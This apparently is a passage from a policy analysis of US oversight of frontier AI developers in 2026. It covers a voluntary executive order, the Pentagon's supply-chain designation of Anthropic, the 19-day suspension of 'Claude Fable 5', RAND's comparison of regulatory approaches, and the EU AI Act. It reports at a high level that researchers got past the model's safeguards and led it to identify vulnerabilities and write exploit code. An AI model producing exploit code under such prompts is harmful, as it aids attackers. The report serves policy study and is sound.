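The industry and other parts of the White House soon resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Tech Policy Press reports that he argued Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months whatever American companies did, so he wanted to strengthen American computer systems and leave American developers alone.

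By 20 May an executive order was ready, and the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called off the signing about three hours beforehand. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign.

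People in the industry fought a process that companies could have declined, not a licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write that the abandoned order had disclaimed any mandatory authority. Other accounts describe the May plan as a mandatory 90-day review, but they may refer to an earlier draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits Sacks with keeping the June order's review short and voluntary, and says that others had pushed to make it mandatory.

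This suggests that companies will cooperate on terms they find tolerable and lobby hard over them. It also shows that a threat of compulsion can fade quickly. By June, a company that had joined only to avoid a licensing law would have had much less reason to stay.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, not whether the government could test it. Government agencies had been testing the model since 2024.

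The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 4 March 2026, days after Trump's ban on federal use of Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

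Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one and found that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. A month later an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The Washington judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They cared instead that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to stop the model from doing military work that the department considered part of the contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling covers only the Defense Department's work, and other agencies may still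 buy from Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

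The dispute is therefore poor evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing to be tested. But it shows that a developer can cooperate on security for years and still lose government business over something else. If the ruling stands, companies with Pentagon contracts have a new reason to be cautious about adopting restrictions the Pentagon dislikes, even for safety reasons.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

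Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the voluntary order. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Anthropic said at launch, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. It is unclear whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the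 Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although the government had not ordered a complete shutdown. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Officials must either have realised that a complete shutdown was likely or have failed to consider how the company could comply.

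Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. Every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back. But CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards, if Anthropic reported it fairly, makes the order harder to justify on technical grounds. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic, pointing out that Anthropic had itself described the technology as dangerous and that a government would eventually believe it (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

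On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic made its promises of early access, staff and compute on the same day.

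#### How voluntary the arrangements are

Under the June order, section 3 cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. Ten days after promising not to require permission to release a model, the government in effect took one off the market with its letter of 12 June. The letter relied on export controls, a separate body of law that restricts what foreigners may receive, so section 3 gave Anthropic no protection. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter an escalation in the use of such controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

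Bove cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. If the report is accurate, Anthropic received an order after refusing a voluntary request. Other developers will probably consider this when officials next ask them to cooperate voluntarily.

Anthropic's commitments of 30 June are the clearest public example of a developer making promises under pressure. Anthropic made them while the government controlled whether it could sell its newest product. The company says that some of them describe work it was already doing, and it might well have offered the others anyway. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI signed with CAISI under comparable pressure. In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier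 models* that it was still an open question whether the new reviews were truly voluntary.

Pressure of this kind may not encourage cooperation. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and was still cut off. In the two-developer example, a penalty of 2 for staying out would persuade both developers to join. If the same penalty could apply to either developer whether or not it had joined, it would lower all the results equally and would not change their choice. The threat can work only if companies know what they must do to avoid the penalty.

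Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was in a dispute with officials, so it had an interest in saying this. Even so, it would accept a legal power to stop its products in exchange for knowing how officials would use that power.

### Developers outside the arrangements

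Meta was not among the five developers that had agreements with CAISI in May 2026. It later signed the White House accord, but it is unclear whether it has since made an agreement with CAISI. Many smaller developers are also outside these arrangements, some because officials never briefed them on the review process.

Chinese developers are the largest group that American arrangements do not reach. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models without an agreement because it can download the published weights. It can measure what these models do, but it cannot make the developer fix problems, and it gets access only once the weights are public.

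Restrictions are hard to apply to open weights after release because nobody controls the copies. Fable 5 went offline within hours of a single letter because customers reached it through services that Anthropic could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights, people around the world would have kept running the model on their own machines.

Early access for defenders works less well with open models for the same reason. A developer can usefully give trusted partners a model a month before publishing the weights, but it can't extend that period if the partners find something alarming after publication. The White House framework reportedly leaves out open models.

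Strict treatment of closed models may therefore achieve less than it appears. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5's exploit demonstration, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. The comparison is limited because the task was easy enough for Anthropic's small Haiku model, but it does support Sacks's warning that restrictions on American companies will not keep hacking tools from everyone.

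His conclusion that developers should be left alone doesn't follow, though. A delay of several months before an ability spreads gives defenders time to repair software, but they can use that time only if someone tests the leading models and warns them.

The best time to act on an open model is before its release, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Developers willing to do the same can join a voluntary programme, but only a law in a country where they do business is likely to influence those who are unwilling.

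### RAND's comparison of four approaches

In a 2025 RAND report, Mitch and colleagues asked how the United States could get AI developers to protect their systems better. They studied how it had done this with companies in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records and payment cards. They count seven sets of rules, though their overview lists eight. They also read earlier research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

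Mitch and colleagues found that successful rules need four things: a body with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for those who fail to comply. They sketched three systems of rules for AI that would have all of these, added voluntary collaboration as a fourth approach, and rated each approach as follows.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in keeping the burden on industry low |
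|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | Low |
| Security approval as a condition of selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration with government | Low | Low | High |

Voluntary collaboration rates low on security because it improves only certain areas, such as information sharing, and only at companies that choose to work with the government. It rates low on compliance because companies set their own standards and may see little profit in strict ones. If a stolen model would mostly harm people outside the company, the company has too little reason to pay for protection against the best state hackers. Voluntary collaboration ties with industry certification for the best rating on burden, since each company decides for itself what to do.

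These ratings are informed judgements. The RAND team had little public data on how secure companies were under each set of rules, and says it could not draw firm conclusions about which set produces the best security. It spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. The order of the approaches is plausible, but the gap between "low" and "medium-low" is not a measurement.

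The RAND team's burden rating, based on the reasoning that voluntary collaboration imposes no burden on developers, looks less secure after 2026. Anthropic lost its newest product for 19 days when testing arrangements were voluntary and there was no published rule on which jailbreaks would justify a suspension. Something similar could have happened under any of the four approaches, because enforced standards would not have repealed export controls. But a company is more likely to avoid a surprise suspension if it can read the rules beforehand.

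Some of RAND's cases support compulsion. After a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity, electricity companies set up voluntary reliability standards, but some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry's own group had asked for the legal authority to enforce them because it could not make its members comply.

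Other cases show compulsory rules working badly. The office that enforces privacy rules for American health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. The government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update, and the law behind it expired in 2023. Approval of cloud services for federal use was so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones. A law that gives an agency power over AI models but not enough skilled staff could easily work just as badly, and CAISI is already short of money and people.

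### The European Union and Illinois

The European Union has already made some of this work compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties also apply to developers of open models above that level.

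These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

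The Act still leaves room for cooperation. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and it can show that it complies by signing the code of practice or in some other way. It could delay a launch in Europe while selling the model elsewhere, so the Commission's power over an American company depends on how much the company wants European customers.

By December 2026 the powers were only four months old, too short a time to show whether they make models more secure. An early sign would be whether outside evaluators get more time than the week or so that some had in 2025. If they do not, the rules are probably changing companies' documents more than their practices.

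Illinois has turned to audits, in which private specialists do much of the checking, so the state needs fewer experts of its own. There is no public evidence yet of what its law has changed. Like California, Illinois will face a shortage of qualified, independent evaluators. If an audit law is passed before there are enough good auditors, poor auditors may write many of the reports.

### The case for each approach

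The case for enforced standards is strongest where a failure would mainly hurt people outside the company. If a foreign state steals a developer's model weights, the developer may survive with some embarrassment while other people suffer the attacks that follow. Only a law can bind a developer that would rather not take part. A law can also limit officials by defining what evidence they need before they stop a release and by giving the company a way to appeal.

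Approval for federal use is quicker, because the White House can change purchasing policy without a new law from Congress. Developers that want government customers would have a reason to meet strict standards, and others could ignore them. But as the Anthropic dispute shows, a company that the government has banned for other reasons has nothing to gain from meeting the standards, and companies may suspect that approval depends on politics as well as security.

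Industry certification would let people who know how the systems work write the rules and revise them quickly. It could work if large customers, insurers and cloud companies refused to deal with uncertified developers. Without that pressure, developers would be tempted to agree on standards they already meet.

Voluntary collaboration works better than its ratings suggest for finding unknown flaws, which was the task in the 2025 tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. A law could require a company to hand over a model and documents, but it would be hard to compel an engineer to mention the part of the system that worries her. Testers can also change a voluntary programme within days when a new kind of attack appears, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a law.

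Each approach serves a different purpose, so combining them makes more sense than relying on one. A law could require every frontier developer to take a few basic steps, such as testing models before release, protecting the weights and quickly warning anyone whose systems a model enters. The detailed work of finding and repairing weaknesses could stay voluntary. In the two-developer example, a law that made both join would give each a gain of 1, leaving both better off than if neither joined. A careful developer could therefore want such a law out of self-interest.

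The electricity industry combined voluntary cooperation with compulsion. Its own group drafted the standards and the government made them binding, although a later review found that the cybersecurity standards fell short of best practice in places. AI companies are already drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, and a legislature could adopt a version of it after independent experts had checked it for gaps that favor the companies.

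The main danger in combining voluntary cooperation with compulsion is that companies will be less willing to show testers weaknesses that could lead to enforcement. UK AISI has no power to punish companies, which may be one reason they let it see so much. Governments could make companies less guarded by giving testing and enforcement to separate bodies, with a rule about what information may pass between them. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger, and companies would have to trust officials not to interpret that exception too broadly.
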